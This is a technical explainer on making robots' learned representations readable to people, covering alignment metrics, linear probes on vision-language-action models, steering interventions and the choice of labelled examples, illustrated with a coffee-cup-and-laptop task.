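# Explaining a robot's learned representation to people through labelled examples, language and visualisations

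## What a robot's learned representation is and why people need to read it

A robot that learns a task from people computes a representation of the scene from its observations and uses it to choose or evaluate its actions. The representation is a set of values, usually far smaller than the raw data from the robot's cameras and joints. People can't see these values by watching the robot, and in many current robots they are long lists of numbers that would mean little even to someone who could see them. Explaining a learned representation means turning these values into something a person can check, such as labelled situations, sentences or pictures, ideally before the robot acts on a mistake. This work is part of human-robot interaction and borrows many of its methods from research on interpreting neural networks.

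A recurring example in this literature is a robot arm carrying a cup of coffee across a table, with a laptop on the table and a person sitting nearby. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020) describes experiments with a real JACO arm and lists what a person at that table might care about: the angle of the cup, the height of the hand above the table, whether the hand passes over the laptop, and how close it comes to people, which matters more in front of them than at their side. Each of these is a feature, which is one aspect of a situation written as a number. In the follow-up, *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), the laptop feature is max{0.3 − d, 0}, where d is the horizontal distance in metres between the hand and the laptop. It falls from 0.3 directly above the laptop to 0.1 at 20 centimetres, and is zero at 30 centimetres and beyond.

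The robot may have learned something other than what the person intended. If the laptop stood at the left end of the table in every training run, "keep right" and "keep away from the laptop" produce much the same movements, so a learning algorithm could learn either rule. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) distinguishes three such mistakes. A robot's features can be incomplete (no laptop among them), over-specified (they include an irrelevant bowl), or defined at the wrong level of generality, as when the robot avoids laptops but not the phone lying next to one. Researchers use the term "misalignment" for the mismatch between what the robot's representation tracks and what the person cares about.

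### From observation to action

Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, reviewed over a hundred papers on robot learning and gave the problem a common notation. Neither the robot nor the person sees the full state of the world. The robot receives observations, o_R, such as joint angles, camera images or object positions, and the person receives their own, o_H, through eyes and ears. Each then reduces the observations to what the task seems to need, the robot to φ_R(o_R) and the person to φ_H(o_H). Bobu and colleagues take the assumption that people do this from cognitive psychology and neuroscience.

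A policy is the rule by which a robot uses φ_R to turn observations into actions. A reward function scores situations or whole trajectories by how well they meet the robot's goal. It is often a weighted sum of features, so a large negative weight on the laptop feature makes the arm go around the laptop. A robot can learn a policy by copying demonstrations, which are whole trajectories that a person performs to teach the task. It can also infer a reward function that would explain the demonstrations, then use it to plan. Either way, the person acts on φ_H while the robot interprets the demonstrations through φ_R, so a robot that does not track laptops cannot recognise that a detour was made to avoid one.

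Many newer robots run on a vision-language-action model (VLA), a large neural network that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot actions. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues, 2026) describes the design these models share. A model pretrained on images and text encodes the scene and the instruction together as an embedding, a learned vector of numbers whose individual entries need not mean anything to a person. Either the same network or a separate "action expert" then predicts movements from the embedding.

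### Why watching the robot is not enough

Bobu and colleagues hold that watching a robot work, the obvious way to find out what it has learned, rarely reveals the underlying reason for a failure. A robot learning by watching a person faces the same difficulty. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes someone teaching the coffee task who concentrates on keeping the cup upright and lets the distance to the laptop vary. The robot later keeps the cup upright but passes uncomfortably close to the laptop, because it could not tell whether the teacher was indifferent to the laptop or just concentrating on the cup.

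In their model, the probability that a person demonstrates a given trajectory is proportional to exp(Σ β_i θ_i φ_i), where φ_i is the total of feature i along the trajectory, θ_i is how much the person values it, and β_i is how consistently they attended to it while demonstrating. Only the product of β_i and θ_i enters the formula, so the two can't be estimated separately from the demonstrations. When β_i is close to zero, every value of θ_i fits the data equally well, and more demonstrations given with the same inattention do not help.

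A robot's behaviour is easier to interpret than a person's in one respect, because a robot generally pursues its reward function more steadily than a distracted human does. But a person watching the robot does not know which features it represents. Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025) point out in *Masked IRL* that a single trajectory past a laptop and a person is consistent with wanting to stay close to the person, avoiding the laptop, both, or preferring curved paths. Their simulated users could seek, avoid or ignore each feature, so even five features gave 242 distinct preferences.

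Gerigk and colleagues tested two VLAs on physical hardware. The VLAs were built on different vision-language models but learned from the same demonstrations to place a cup on a left or right target as instructed. In training, the left-hand task always came with a purple cup and a blue towel in the background, and the right-hand task with a green cup and no towel. Both VLAs succeeded every time with these pairings. The researchers then swapped the cues, asking for the left target with the cup and background from the right-hand task, and the reverse. One VLA still succeeded in 47.5% of trials, while the other never succeeded and always went for the target that matched the scenery. Watching the trials with familiar pairings would not have revealed this difference. The sample is small, with one trained model per condition and forty swapped trials each. Chance variation between trials is unlikely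 to explain so large a gap, but chance in training may have contributed to it.

Crossed cues can be less visible than a towel, such as the position of the camera. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned π0, a VLA already trained on large robot datasets, on two tasks, each filmed from a different camera position. When asked for the second task from the first camera position, the real arm tended to carry out the first task, because the policy had linked the viewpoint to the action. Its success rate on such swapped requests was 0.2. After the team added demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both positions, the rate rose to 0.75 and the shortcut no longer appeared in their tests.

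These failures did show up in behaviour once somebody changed the conditions, which is some reason to think people need better tests more than they need explanations. But both teams knew what to change because they had planted the misleading cue themselves. Xing and colleagues concede that their analysis does not identify which correlations a policy exploits after training on a huge mixed dataset, and they call for interpretability methods that would. A household user is in a worse position, because they would have to guess that the towel matters.

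Another response is to train the network not to rely on the shortcut. Gerigk and colleagues also tried this, using a training method that makes it harder for the network to infer the task from the image alone, and success under crossed cues rose to 92.5% and 100% for the two robots. The method was less reliable in simulation, where one of three training runs of π0.5, a later relative of π0, produced a model that still followed the misleading cue about 90% of the time. People given a robot trained this way would want to be able to check whether it still follows that cue.

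People may also need to spot a bad representation before the robot acts on it. Bobu and colleagues mention self-driving cars, where a passenger may not be able to wait and learn about the problem from its consequences.

### Four kinds of representation

How easily people can read a robot's learned representation depends on how its designers built it. Bobu and colleagues sort these representations into four kinds and rate how readable each is. They based the ratings on their own judgement of the literature and did not test them with readers.

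Some robots use raw observations as their representation, so that φ_R(o_R) = o_R. This includes everything the person cares about that the sensors picked up, along with everything else they recorded. Bobu and colleagues call this a black box. They include end-to-end methods in this category, in which a network maps images directly to actions or rewards and the designers set no part of it aside as "the representation". A VLA seems to belong in this category too, although the vectors inside it are embeddings, which interpretability researchers try to read.

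A feature set is a list like the one for the coffee task earlier, with cup angle, height and distances each computed by its own function. Bobu and colleagues rate its readability as high because every entry has a name. But nobody can list in advance everything users might care about. Robots can learn new features from people, for instance through a "feature trace", in which the person guides the arm from a position where the feature is strong (directly over the laptop) to one where it has faded. Each addition takes effort, though, and irrelevant entries also do harm. The test scene in *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) includes an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker beside the laptop, and the robot's list of available features contains the distance to each of them.

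With a feature embedding, the network learns all the entries of a short vector jointly, and no entry has to correspond to anything in particular. Bobu and colleagues say embeddings "may be interpretable to the system designer", which leaves out the robot's user. Unsupervised methods learn the embedding from proxy tasks such as reconstructing the camera image or predicting what happens next. When the resulting factors do match human concepts, Bobu and colleagues attribute the match mostly to spurious correlation. Supervised methods use human input about the representation itself and tend to capture more of what people care about, but they require more human work.

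Graphs store entities and the relations between them, such as a mug on top of a table, or break a task into a hierarchy of subtasks. They too are rated highly for readability, but they take considerable effort to build and maintain, and the number of possible links grows with the square of the number of entities. Newer versions learn embeddings of the graph to save that effort, which makes them less readable.

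Of the four, the representations that scale most easily, and that power VLAs, are hard for people to read. People had to construct the readable ones by hand or teach them piece by piece.

### A measure of alignment

Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment*, define representational alignment as the extent to which the internal representations of two or more information-processing systems agree. They also warn against inferring it from performance: in some studies, image-recognition models that performed better agreed less with human judgements. Bobu and colleagues wanted a version for robots, and they start from four desiderata. The representation should

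1. capture every aspect of the task that matters to the person;
2. leave out aspects that do not matter;
3. take the person little time and effort to teach;
4. lend itself to interpretation and explanation.

They then write alignment as a quantity ψ for the robot to maximise:

ψ(φ_R, φ_H) = −min_F Σ_s ‖Fᵀφ_R(o_R) − φ_H(o_H)‖² − λ · dim(Φ_R)

The robot observes each situation s as o_R, and the person observes it as o_H. The matrix F is a linear map that predicts each human concept as a weighted sum of the robot's internal values. The squared double bars give the squared distance between the prediction and the person's actual values, and the sum adds up this error over all situations. The "min" selects the F with the smallest total error. The last term is a penalty on the length of the robot's representation, equal to the number of entries, dim(Φ_R), times a number λ that the designer picks.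 Both terms have a minus sign, so alignment is high when the error is small and the representation is short.

The error term penalises a representation for missing anything that matters, and the length penalty discourages it from including anything else. Restricting F to linear maps is a proxy for ease of teaching, because a more flexible map might need an impractical number of human labels before anyone could trust it. The objective has no separate term for explainability.

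Suppose a robot's representation holds three numbers: cup tilt plus height, cup tilt minus height, and distance to the laptop. Half the sum of the first two numbers is the tilt, and half their difference is the height, so a linear map recovers all three concepts with zero error. The representation is therefore perfectly recoverable under the formula, even though a person could not make sense of the first two numbers as they stand. If the laptop distance were removed, no map, linear or not, could recover it in scenes where the laptop moves independently of the cup.

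The length penalty is crude because it counts an entry for the distance to a fork the same as one for the distance to the laptop. A more serious problem is that the sum covers every possible situation, while any actual measurement uses a sample. If the laptop and table edge coincide throughout the sample, a robot that tracks only the table edge gets a perfect recovery score. Also, the formula measures what can be read out of φ_R, which may differ from what the robot acts on. Gerigk and colleagues found that after their corrective training, a simple linear model could still predict from the visual features which task a picture belonged to, even though the robots had largely stopped using this information to choose their actions.

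Bobu and colleagues assemble measurements of alignment itself. In one comparison, rewards that robots learned using features a person had taught one at a time had about a third of the error of rewards learned from raw observations. This advantage largely disappeared when the features were noisy. A list of named features can therefore be wrong about what the names refer to, even if people rate it as highly readable.

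### The proposed explanation

Explainability needs no term in the formula, Bobu and colleagues argue, because it comes "almost for free" once the other conditions hold. Suppose that someone has fitted a good approximate map from the robot's representation to the person's concepts (from labels that people provide, for instance). This is the translation function, f̂. The robot can then explain itself by showing the person pairs of the form

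⟨o_H, f̂(φ_R(o_R))⟩

The left half is the situation as the person perceives it. The right half is the robot's representation of the same situation, which the robot computes from its own observations and translates into human terms with f̂. In the coffee task, the pair might be a view of the table from the person's chair and a label giving the translated values for cup tilt, height and distance to the laptop. If the picture shows the cup directly over the laptop and the label puts it half a metre away, the person has found a mismatch that could have gone unnoticed through a hundred smooth deliveries.

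As well as labelled examples, Bobu and colleagues suggest tools that convert f̂ into language or visualisations, since f̂ must itself be understandable to the person. These tools would have to convey how the robot's internal values make up "distance to the laptop" in general, whereas a label gives only the output of the translation for one scene. Bobu and colleagues do not specify what the tools would look like. Two years earlier, Bobu and Peng (2022) observed in *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans* that researchers had done less work on how a robot can communicate what it has learned than on how people can instruct it. They suggested simulated demonstrations and natural language as possible ways for a robot to do so.

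The robot could also use the same pairs to teach the person. It may see a useful tool that is hidden from the person, or know a use for the tool that the person does not know, and labelled situations would be one way to share this. An unexpected label may therefore reflect a gap in either the robot's representation or the person's, and the pair alone is not enough to tell which.

All of this is a proposal. Bobu and colleagues state that they offer no practical solution to their own objective, and they report no experiment in which anyone looked at a labelled pair, in the coffee task or elsewhere. The phrase "almost for free" is also accurate only if the person's concepts are easy to recover from the robot's representation, which their own survey gives little reason to expect. Researchers have to find out case by case whether a usable f̂ exists for an embedding inside a VLA.

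## Fitting a translation from the robot's representation to human concepts

Engineers usually look for a translation function f̂ by fitting a linear probe, a linear model trained to predict a known concept from a network's internal values. They collect situations labelled with the correct value of the concept, record the internal values of the robot's network in each one, and find the weighted sum of those values that comes closest to the labels. That sum translates only one concept, so they have to fit another for each further concept a person wants to check.

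### The fitting procedure

The engineer starts by choosing a concept and a way to measure it. "Distance to the laptop" could mean the distance in centimetres or the laptop feature from the coffee task, which is zero beyond 30 centimetres. A robot that learned the feature doesn't need to distinguish a laptop at 30 centimetres from one at 50, so a probe for distance in centimetres could make a good representation look faulty.

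Each situation then needs a label giving the value of the concept. Software can compute the labels in a simulator, but on a real table someone has to measure the distance or, for a concept such as "holds the mug by the handle", watch the run and record what happened. *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) allows both kinds of label.

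The next step is to run the robot's network on the same situations and record its internal values. A VLA offers many to choose from. It processes the scene as a sequence of tokens, which are small pieces of image or text, and each layer of the network holds a long vector for each token. Buurmeijer and colleagues average these vectors within a layer, on the assumption that the average keeps most of the relevant information, which leaves one vector x per situation and layer. For each layer they then fit

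f̂(x) = Wᵀx + b

where W holds one weight for each entry of x, and b is a constant. They choose the W and b that give the smallest squared error between f̂(x) and the labels, or use a comparable measure of error for yes-or-no concepts. The robot's own network stays as it was.

Finally, the engineer tests f̂ on situations not used in the fitting. Successive camera frames from one run are nearly identical, so if they are split between fitting and testing, a probe can score well on near copies of its training data. Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* by holding out entire episodes. Researchers usually report the score for a numerical concept as R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average.

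### An example with three scenes

Suppose a robot's embedding has two entries and someone has measured the laptop distance in three scenes. The embeddings are (0.2, 0.1), (0.6, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.5), and the distances are 10, 30 and 30 centimetres. When the first entry rises from 0.2 to 0.6, the distance increases by 20 centimetres, so the first entry's weight is 50. When the second entry rises from 0.1 to 0.5, the distance doesn't change, so its weight is zero. The constant is also zero, so f̂ is 50 times the first entry, which reproduces all three labels exactly.

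In a new scene the first entry is 0.4, so f̂ gives 20 centimetres. The tape measure gives 50.

This error shows that f̂ is unreliable outside the scenes used to fit it. It also shows that no linear map fits all four scenes exactly, because the original three already determine both weights and the constant. The error alone doesn't identify the cause. The first entry might track the distance to the table's edge, which happened to match the laptop distance in the original scenes. The embedding might instead encode the laptop distance nonlinearly, so that a weighted sum cannot recover it. The person might also have misread the tape.

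The engineer can narrow this down by moving the laptop from 20 to 50 centimetres away and leaving everything else in place. If the embedding stays the same, no map can recover the distance in these scenes, and the robot's representation is missing something the person cares about. If the embedding changes, it contains some information about the laptop, and more labels may lead to a better map.

We also can't tell from the error what the arm will do. If the robot acts on its first entry as if the laptop were 20 centimetres away, it will make a needless detour, but its policy might depend on the second entry or on neither. Even if f̂ had matched the tape measure, that would have been only mildly reassuring, because a robot that tracks the table's edge can get one more scene right by luck.

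### Why a linear map

In their alignment objective, Bobu and colleagues restrict the translation to linear maps, mainly so that fitting it needs fewer human labels. In the example, a linear map has three numbers to fit, while a neural network with two layers of 64 units has more than 4,000, even with only two entries as input.

The other reason is that a flexible map can compute a concept that the robot never represented. For example, a powerful enough network can work out the distance to a laptop from the pixels of a camera image. If an engineer attaches such a network to a robot that ignores laptops but whose internal values still preserve most of the image, the network will output accurate distances. The engineer will have built a laptop detector without learning anything about the robot. A weighted sum can compute much less on its own, so its success is stronger evidence that the robot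 represents the concept.

A linear probe can miss information that the embedding contains. If an embedding stores the positions of the hand and the laptop as separate coordinates, calculating the distance between them involves squares and a square root. A linear probe for distance may then do badly even though the robot has everything it needs to keep clear of the laptop. A low score therefore means that the concept is not a weighted sum of the embedding's values, but the embedding may still contain the information needed to calculate it. In this case the engineer could probe for the two positions and calculate the distance from them.

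Linearity is also less of a safeguard when the embedding is long. Jeong and colleagues probed OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA, an open VLA. Its last layer holds 56 vectors of 4,096 numbers for the actions it is about to output, or 229,376 numbers per state, and they had 788 labelled states. A linear map with so many more weights than labels can usually reproduce any set of labels, so they first compressed the numbers to the 256 combinations that varied most.

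### Control tasks

Even the three-scene example has this problem. Swapping the first two labels gives distances of 30, 10 and 30 centimetres, and the map (−50 × first entry) + (50 × second entry) + 35 fits these false labels exactly. A perfect fit on the training scenes therefore doesn't show that the translation is correct.

Testing on held-out scenes removes much of the problem, but some things recur from scene to scene. A control task, a method researchers developed for probing language models, can measure what remains in robots too. Suppose the scenes contain twenty different mugs. The engineer assigns each mug an arbitrary number, keeps it fixed across scenes, and trains the same kind of probe to predict it. The robot's representation should not encode these numbers, so a probe that predicts them in new scenes has memorised which number goes with which mug. If the probes score 0.90 on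 the arbitrary numbers and 0.95 on the real concept, the 0.95 is weak evidence that the robot represents the concept. It would be much more convincing if the control score were 0.10.

Another check is to fit the probe to an untrained network of the same shape. Random weights preserve much of the input, so a probe can score well even on an untrained network, and only the improvement over that score can come from what the robot learned. Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023) used this comparison for a robot arm in *SIRL*. In their simulations, the untrained embedding often predicted people's preferences better than embeddings trained on questions about which trajectory a person preferred. They attribute this to the questions having taught the network features that merely correlated with the preferences in the training data.

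### Teaching a representation that is easier to translate

When a probe does badly, people can work on improving the representation instead of labelling more data for the probe. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* uses feature traces to do this for one concept at a time. For the laptop feature, the person guides the robot's hand away from the laptop several times, in different directions and from different heights, without having to state a distance. The algorithm assumes only that the feature grows weaker along each trace, so every pair of positions on a trace provides a comparison. The average trace in the experiments had 39 positions, which gives 741 comparisons.

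A small neural network φ learns from these comparisons through the formula

P(s > s′) = exp(φ(s)) / (exp(φ(s)) + exp(φ(s′)))

where P(s > s′) is the probability that position s shows the feature more strongly than position s′. A slip of the hand does limited damage, because the formula makes a wrongly ordered pair unlikely but not impossible. Additional comparisons treat the starting points of all traces as equal, and likewise the end points, so that separate traces share a scale.

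The trained network becomes a new entry in the robot's representation. This entry already estimates the concept, so translating it takes almost no work. Its scale runs from about 1 above the laptop to about 0 wherever the person stopped, rather than in centimetres, and the comparisons constrain the order of the values in between more than their spacing.

An expert taught a real arm six features this way, and the researchers compared the results with the true features at 10,000 positions, many of them far from any trace. With ten traces, most of the learned features closely resembled the true ones, but a feature for passing between two objects matched only in general shape. The researchers also had to train each network on positions alone or orientations alone, because correlations between the two in the raw data made it surprisingly difficult to learn from both. Twelve people then taught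 three features in a simulator, and the accuracy of their features was much closer to the expert's than to an untrained network's. All twelve had a technical background, and the researchers told them which features to teach. The study did not address the harder question of whether people can notice a missing feature and teach it on their own.

People may not be able to break down what they care about into features at all. SIRL (Similarity-based Implicit Representation Learning) asks for something simpler. The person watches three trajectories and picks the two that are most alike. The robot then adjusts its embedding so that the similar trajectories lie close together and the odd one out lies further away. If A and P are the similar pair and N is the odd one out, the error for one answer is

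max(d(A, P) − d(A, N) + α, 0)

where d is the squared distance between two embeddings, and α is a margin by which N should be further away. The method adds the same error with A and P swapped.

The three scenes from the example can stand in for trajectories here. Someone who cares only about the laptop would pair the two scenes at 30 centimetres, (0.6, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.5). But the squared distance between their embeddings is 0.16, the same as between (0.6, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.1). With a margin of 0.1, the error is 0.1 when (0.6, 0.1) is A, and zero when (0.6, 0.5) is A. Training can remove the error by pulling the 30-centimetre scenes together, which shrinks the difference between their second entries, even though the second entry had nothing to do with the laptop.

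To see what the embedding had learned, Bobu, Liu and colleagues froze it, fitted a linear map from it to the true features on 80% of their trajectories, and measured the error on the remaining 20%. In a simulated arm task with 2,037 input numbers and four relevant features, the SIRL embedding gave the lowest error of the methods they tried, provided it had enough answers. They tested it with between 100 and 1,000 answers, all from a simulated person who never made a mistake.

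Real people's answers helped less than simulated ones. Ten participants each answered 100 similarity questions about a simulated arm, where only the height above the table and the distance to the laptop mattered. The resulting embedding was about twice as predictive of these features as an untrained one. It also helped the robot learn participants' preferences, though by a smaller margin than in the simulations, and it did about as well for a participant whose answers the researchers had left out of training. Some participants found the on-screen view misleading, and some struggled to weigh one feature against the other. As in the feature-trace study, the researchers had explained beforehand which features mattered, and they acknowledge that they "almost 'engineered'" what participants had in mind.

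Similarity answers do not include concept names, so an engineer still needs labelled situations to find out which combination of entries in the representation corresponds to laptop distance. SIRL makes f̂ easier to fit but does not supply it.

In their 2024 review, Bobu and colleagues found only three studies that had measured alignment in a comparable way. One was the study of features that people taught one at a time. In another, Tucker, Zhou and Shah (2022) reported that embeddings trained partly on human task data could be up to 60% better aligned than raw observations. The third was SIRL, where embeddings trained on enough human answers were in most cases better aligned than raw observations or embeddings trained without human input, but those trained on too few answers scored poorly.

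Bobu and colleagues replotted the data from two of these studies, using features that researchers had defined by formula in place of a real person's concepts. Their score also includes the penalty for length, set at 0.0001 per entry. A representation of 2,037 raw numbers would lose about 0.2 to this penalty and an embedding of six entries less than 0.001, so part of any advantage the embedding had over raw observations would come only from its smaller size.

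### Linear probes in vision-language-action models

The robots in those studies had small networks and a handful of relevant features. VLAs are much larger, and nobody designed their embeddings to be translated, but linear probes can still extract a good deal of information from them. In 2025, Lu and colleagues used linear probes to read spatial relations between objects from OpenVLA, and Buurmeijer and colleagues then compared OpenVLA, π0, π0.5 and π0-FAST, a variant of π0 that outputs actions as tokens. They used recordings from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of household tasks, and from two large datasets of real robot arms.

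Probes for the position of the robot's hand reached an R² between 0.81 and 1.00 on held-out data, and probes for its orientation reached between 0.53 and 0.99. Probes predicted almost perfectly whether the gripper was open or closed. Probes for the robot's next movement did clearly worse. Their scores fell by roughly a third from the simulated data to one of the real datasets, while the scores for position hardly changed.

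The high scores should be discounted somewhat. Some of these models receive measurements of the arm's own position as input, so a probe that recovers the position may just be reading back that input. OpenVLA's scores are more informative because it receives a single image and no such measurements. Buurmeijer and colleagues also report each quantity's score from the layer that did best on the held-out data, which slightly favours the probe, and they did not run a control task. The most important limitation for a person at the coffee table is that the probes covered only quantities the datasets happened to record about the robot, which did not include the distance to a laptop.

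Buurmeijer and colleagues suggest that movements are harder to read in real data because human operators' demonstrations vary more than the scripted ones in the simulator. Real recordings are also noisier, which lowers R² even if the underlying structure is linear.

### Quantities that depend on the robot's next action

Anything that the robot's own actions will change is also difficult to predict from an embedding of the current scene. A person may care less about where the cup is now than about where it will be in a second. Two movements can start from the same scene, one towards the laptop and one away from it. The embedding is the same for both, so a probe with fixed weights gives the same prediction for both, and at least one is wrong.

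Jeong and colleagues worked out what a linear probe would have to look like in this situation. The linear representation hypothesis, which comes from research on language models, holds that a high-level concept corresponds to a fixed direction in the network's internal space. In their version for VLAs, the direction depends on the action:

ψ(F_u(x)) = ⟨λ(x), γ(u)⟩

Here x is the physical state, u is a candidate movement, and F_u(x) is the state after that movement. The quantity of interest, such as the height of a mug, is ψ, and λ(x) is the robot's internal representation. The angle brackets stand for a weighted sum of the entries of λ(x), with weights γ(u) that depend on the movement.

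Their simplest case is a small vehicle that can drive forward and turn. Its sideways position after a movement is p + θD + T, where p is its current sideways position, θ is its heading, D is the distance it drives, and T is the sideways shift it gets from turning before driving. Driving one metre straight ahead moves it 10 centimetres sideways if its heading is 0.1, but not at all sideways if its heading is zero. No fixed weights on p and θ can predict the result for every drive, but for a given drive the weights are 1 on p and D on θ, with T added as a constant.

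Jeong and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of physical systems and under certain technical conditions, a long enough representation exists from which weights of this kind can predict several quantities at once to any desired accuracy. They compute the weights from a movement's signature, a list of integrals that records how much of each control the movement uses and in what order. The proof does not show that training a VLA produces such a representation.

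They looked for evidence of this in OpenVLA-OFT on one simulated task, in which the robot puts a white mug on the left plate and a yellow-and-white mug on the right plate. At each of 404 moments, they reset the simulator and tried 32 different eight-step movements. An ordinary probe read the white mug's current height with an R² of 0.96, but the same reading predicted its height after the movement with an R² of only 0.64. Adding a part that depended on the movement raised this to 0.95, and the result for the other mug was similar.

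The effect of a movement also depended on the scene, as the theory predicts. A probe that assigned each movement the same effect in every scene predicted the change in the mugs' positions with an R² of 0.80 to 0.95. Letting the effect vary with the scene raised the R² to between 0.90 and 0.98. Replacing the linear parts with neural networks added at most about 0.03, so restricting the probe to linear maps reduced accuracy very little for these quantities in this model.

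### Readable is not the same as used

The main objection to probing is that a concept can be readable from a network without influencing what the robot does. Because a VLA is pretrained on images, its embedding may well contain the colour of the laptop, even if the arm's movements don't depend on it. Similarly, the misleading cue remained readable in Gerigk and colleagues' retrained robots without influencing their behaviour. This could be dangerous for someone relying on an explanation, because a label that correctly gives the distance to the laptop suggests that the robot will take that distance into account, when it may not.

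The standard reply is to intervene, which means changing the internal values deliberately and observing whether the behaviour changes. A linear probe makes it easy to calculate the change. To raise the translated value to a target t, Buurmeijer and colleagues add the vector

u = (t − f̂(x)) · W / ‖W‖²

to the robot's internal values, where ‖W‖² is the sum of the squared weights. This is the smallest change that does the job. In the three-scene example W is (50, 0), so moving the translated distance from 20 to 30 centimetres takes a change of (0.2, 0), which turns a first entry of 0.4 into 0.6. The probe's output is then 30 by construction. Whether the arm now passes the laptop differently is the actual test.

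Buurmeijer and colleagues first tried this on single outputs. When they shifted the internal values of π0 and π0-FAST along the direction for upward movement, larger shifts generally changed the commanded movement more. They then steered π0.5 on a real arm that had to pick up a mug full of coffee. Without steering, the arm took the mug by the handle in 14% of 50 runs and otherwise by the rim, with a finger in the coffee. They trained the probe on these same 50 runs, which included only about seven handle grasps. Steering along the probe's direction raised the share of handle grasps to 74%, while asking for the handle in the instruction raised it to 46%.

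This is good evidence that the direction influences the grasp, but weaker evidence that it means "handle", because the direction could instead represent something that tends to accompany a handle grasp, such as approaching from one side. To test the label, an engineer has to turn the mug around and check whether the intervention still makes the robot grasp the handle.

Jeong and colleagues provide the clearest example of a direction that predicts a quantity accurately but controls it poorly. They pushed OpenVLA-OFT's internal values by equal amounts in several directions, just before the final stage that converts those values into movements. For each direction, they compared the white mug's height after a strong negative push and a strong positive one. The ordinary probe had read the mug's current height accurately, but its direction lowered the mug by about 2 millimetres instead of raising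 it. Random directions changed the height by less than a millimetre. The researchers then computed a direction by combining their movement-dependent probe with a calculation of how the final stage responds to its inputs. Pushing in this direction raised the mug by about 13 millimetres, as much as the best direction they could compute with the simulator. Across seven quantities, with 20 held-out states each, stronger pushes in directions computed this way steadily increased the quantity in 138 of 140 cases.

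The mug's current height may still play a part in the robot's decisions. The push came at the very end of the network, and earlier layers may already have used the height to choose the movement. A network can also store the same information in several places, so that changing one copy has little effect. Conversely, a large enough push can make a concept seem to matter when it normally doesn't, because it can give the network internal values that no real scene would produce. The experiment also covered only one model and one task. Before telling a person that the robot takes the laptop into account, an engineer would need to try moderate pushes at several layers, compare them with random pushes of the same size, and check that the arm's path changes in the direction the label implies.

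## Showing people labelled examples of what the robot has learned

Once an engineer has fitted a translation function f̂, other people can look at situations labelled with its output. A situation can be a photo of the table, a short clip, or the real table with the arm at rest and the label on a screen beside it. The label might read "distance to the laptop: 30 cm", but this distance is not a measurement.

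By comparing the labels with what they see, people can check only the scenes they are shown. To predict how the robot will treat a new table, they have to infer the rule behind the labels and apply it to unlabelled scenes. The label's name doesn't establish what that rule is, because an engineer chose the name when collecting data for the probe, and the robot's values may follow something that merely coincided with the named feature.

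### Two rules that fit the same labels

Suppose a person sees two scenes with a laptop and nothing else on the table. The laptop is 10 centimetres from the hand in one and 30 in the other, and the labels are 10 and 30. The rule could be "distance to the laptop" or "distance to the nearest device". More scenes like these won't show which it is, because the two rules always agree when there is only one device. A scene with the laptop at 50 centimetres and a phone at 10 would distinguish them, because the label would be 50 under the first rule and 10 under the second.

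The label might also be 30, which fits neither rule. The robot could be averaging the distances to the two devices, or it could be tracking the distance to the laptop only up to 30 centimetres, as the laptop feature from the coffee task does. Moving the phone to 20 centimetres would distinguish between these two possibilities.

| Scene | Distance to laptop | Distance to nearest device | Average distance to devices | Distance to laptop, up to 30 cm |
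|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop at 10 cm | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Laptop at 30 cm | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Laptop at 50 cm, phone at 10 cm | 50 | 10 | 30 | 30 |
| Laptop at 50 cm, phone at 20 cm | 50 | 20 | 35 | 30 |

Someone who wrongly concludes that the robot has learned "nearest device" may leave a phone in its path, even though the robot only keeps clear of laptops.

People's prior expectations also affect what they conclude. Suppose someone considers only the first two rules and gives "laptop" a probability of 80% and "nearest device" 20%. The two laptop-only scenes don't change these probabilities. If the scene with the phone at 10 centimetres gets the label 10, "nearest device" becomes certain if labels are never wrong. If an error produces the other rule's label one time in twenty, the probability of "nearest device" rises only to (0.2 × 0.95) / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.05), or about 83%.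 A second scene of this kind with a matching label raises it to about 99%, if the errors in the two scenes are independent.

### Choosing the examples

A robot's logs may contain thousands of scenes, and a person will look at perhaps twenty. Somebody has to choose them.

Showing the scenes with the highest and lowest values quickly gives people a rough idea of what a value represents. For the laptop distance, the hand is right above the laptop in some pictures and far away in others. Researchers who try to name features inside large networks often start with such extremes. But these scenes show little about what happens in between. A value that rises steadily with distance can have the same top and bottom scenes as one that jumps at 30 centimetres. If the hand also happened to be low whenever it was near the laptop, the person could mistake the value for height. And if an engineer fitted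 f̂ to only a few labels, searching thousands of scenes for the highest value will tend to turn up scenes where f̂ is too high.

Typical cases are closer to what the person will encounter. An engineer can group similar scenes and show one from the middle of each group, or draw scenes at random. But the hand is rarely near the laptop, so most pictures would have the same uninteresting label. Rare problems are also easy to miss. If the robot misrepresents 2% of scenes, a random sample of twenty will include none of them about two times out of three (0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67). Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 150 scenes, more than most people would sit through.

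In a near-identical pair, two scenes differ in one respect, such as the position of the laptop, and the person sees whether the label changes. This makes the cause of a change much easier to identify than it is in two unrelated scenes. Pairs also cancel part of the error in the translation. With a linear map, the difference between the two labels is

f̂(x₁) − f̂(x₂) = Wᵀ(x₁ − x₂)

so a mistake in the constant b drops out, though mistakes in the weights W remain. The drawback is that somebody has to decide what to vary. A pair that differs in the position of the laptop reveals nothing about the phone, and a result from one part of the table may not hold in another. Logs seldom contain such pairs, so someone usually has to stage them or build them in a simulator.

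The engineer can also find scenes where the translation is uncertain by fitting f̂ several times to different parts of the data and picking the scenes where the resulting maps disagree most. Bobu and colleagues mention disagreement among several networks as one way for a robot to detect that its representation doesn't match a person's, but they warn that such a mismatch is hard to distinguish from noise in people's behaviour. Uncertain scenes help the engineer decide what to label next, but they make poor teaching examples because their labels are the most likely to be wrong. If people see them at all, a range such as "15 to 45 cm" would show the uncertainty better than a single number.

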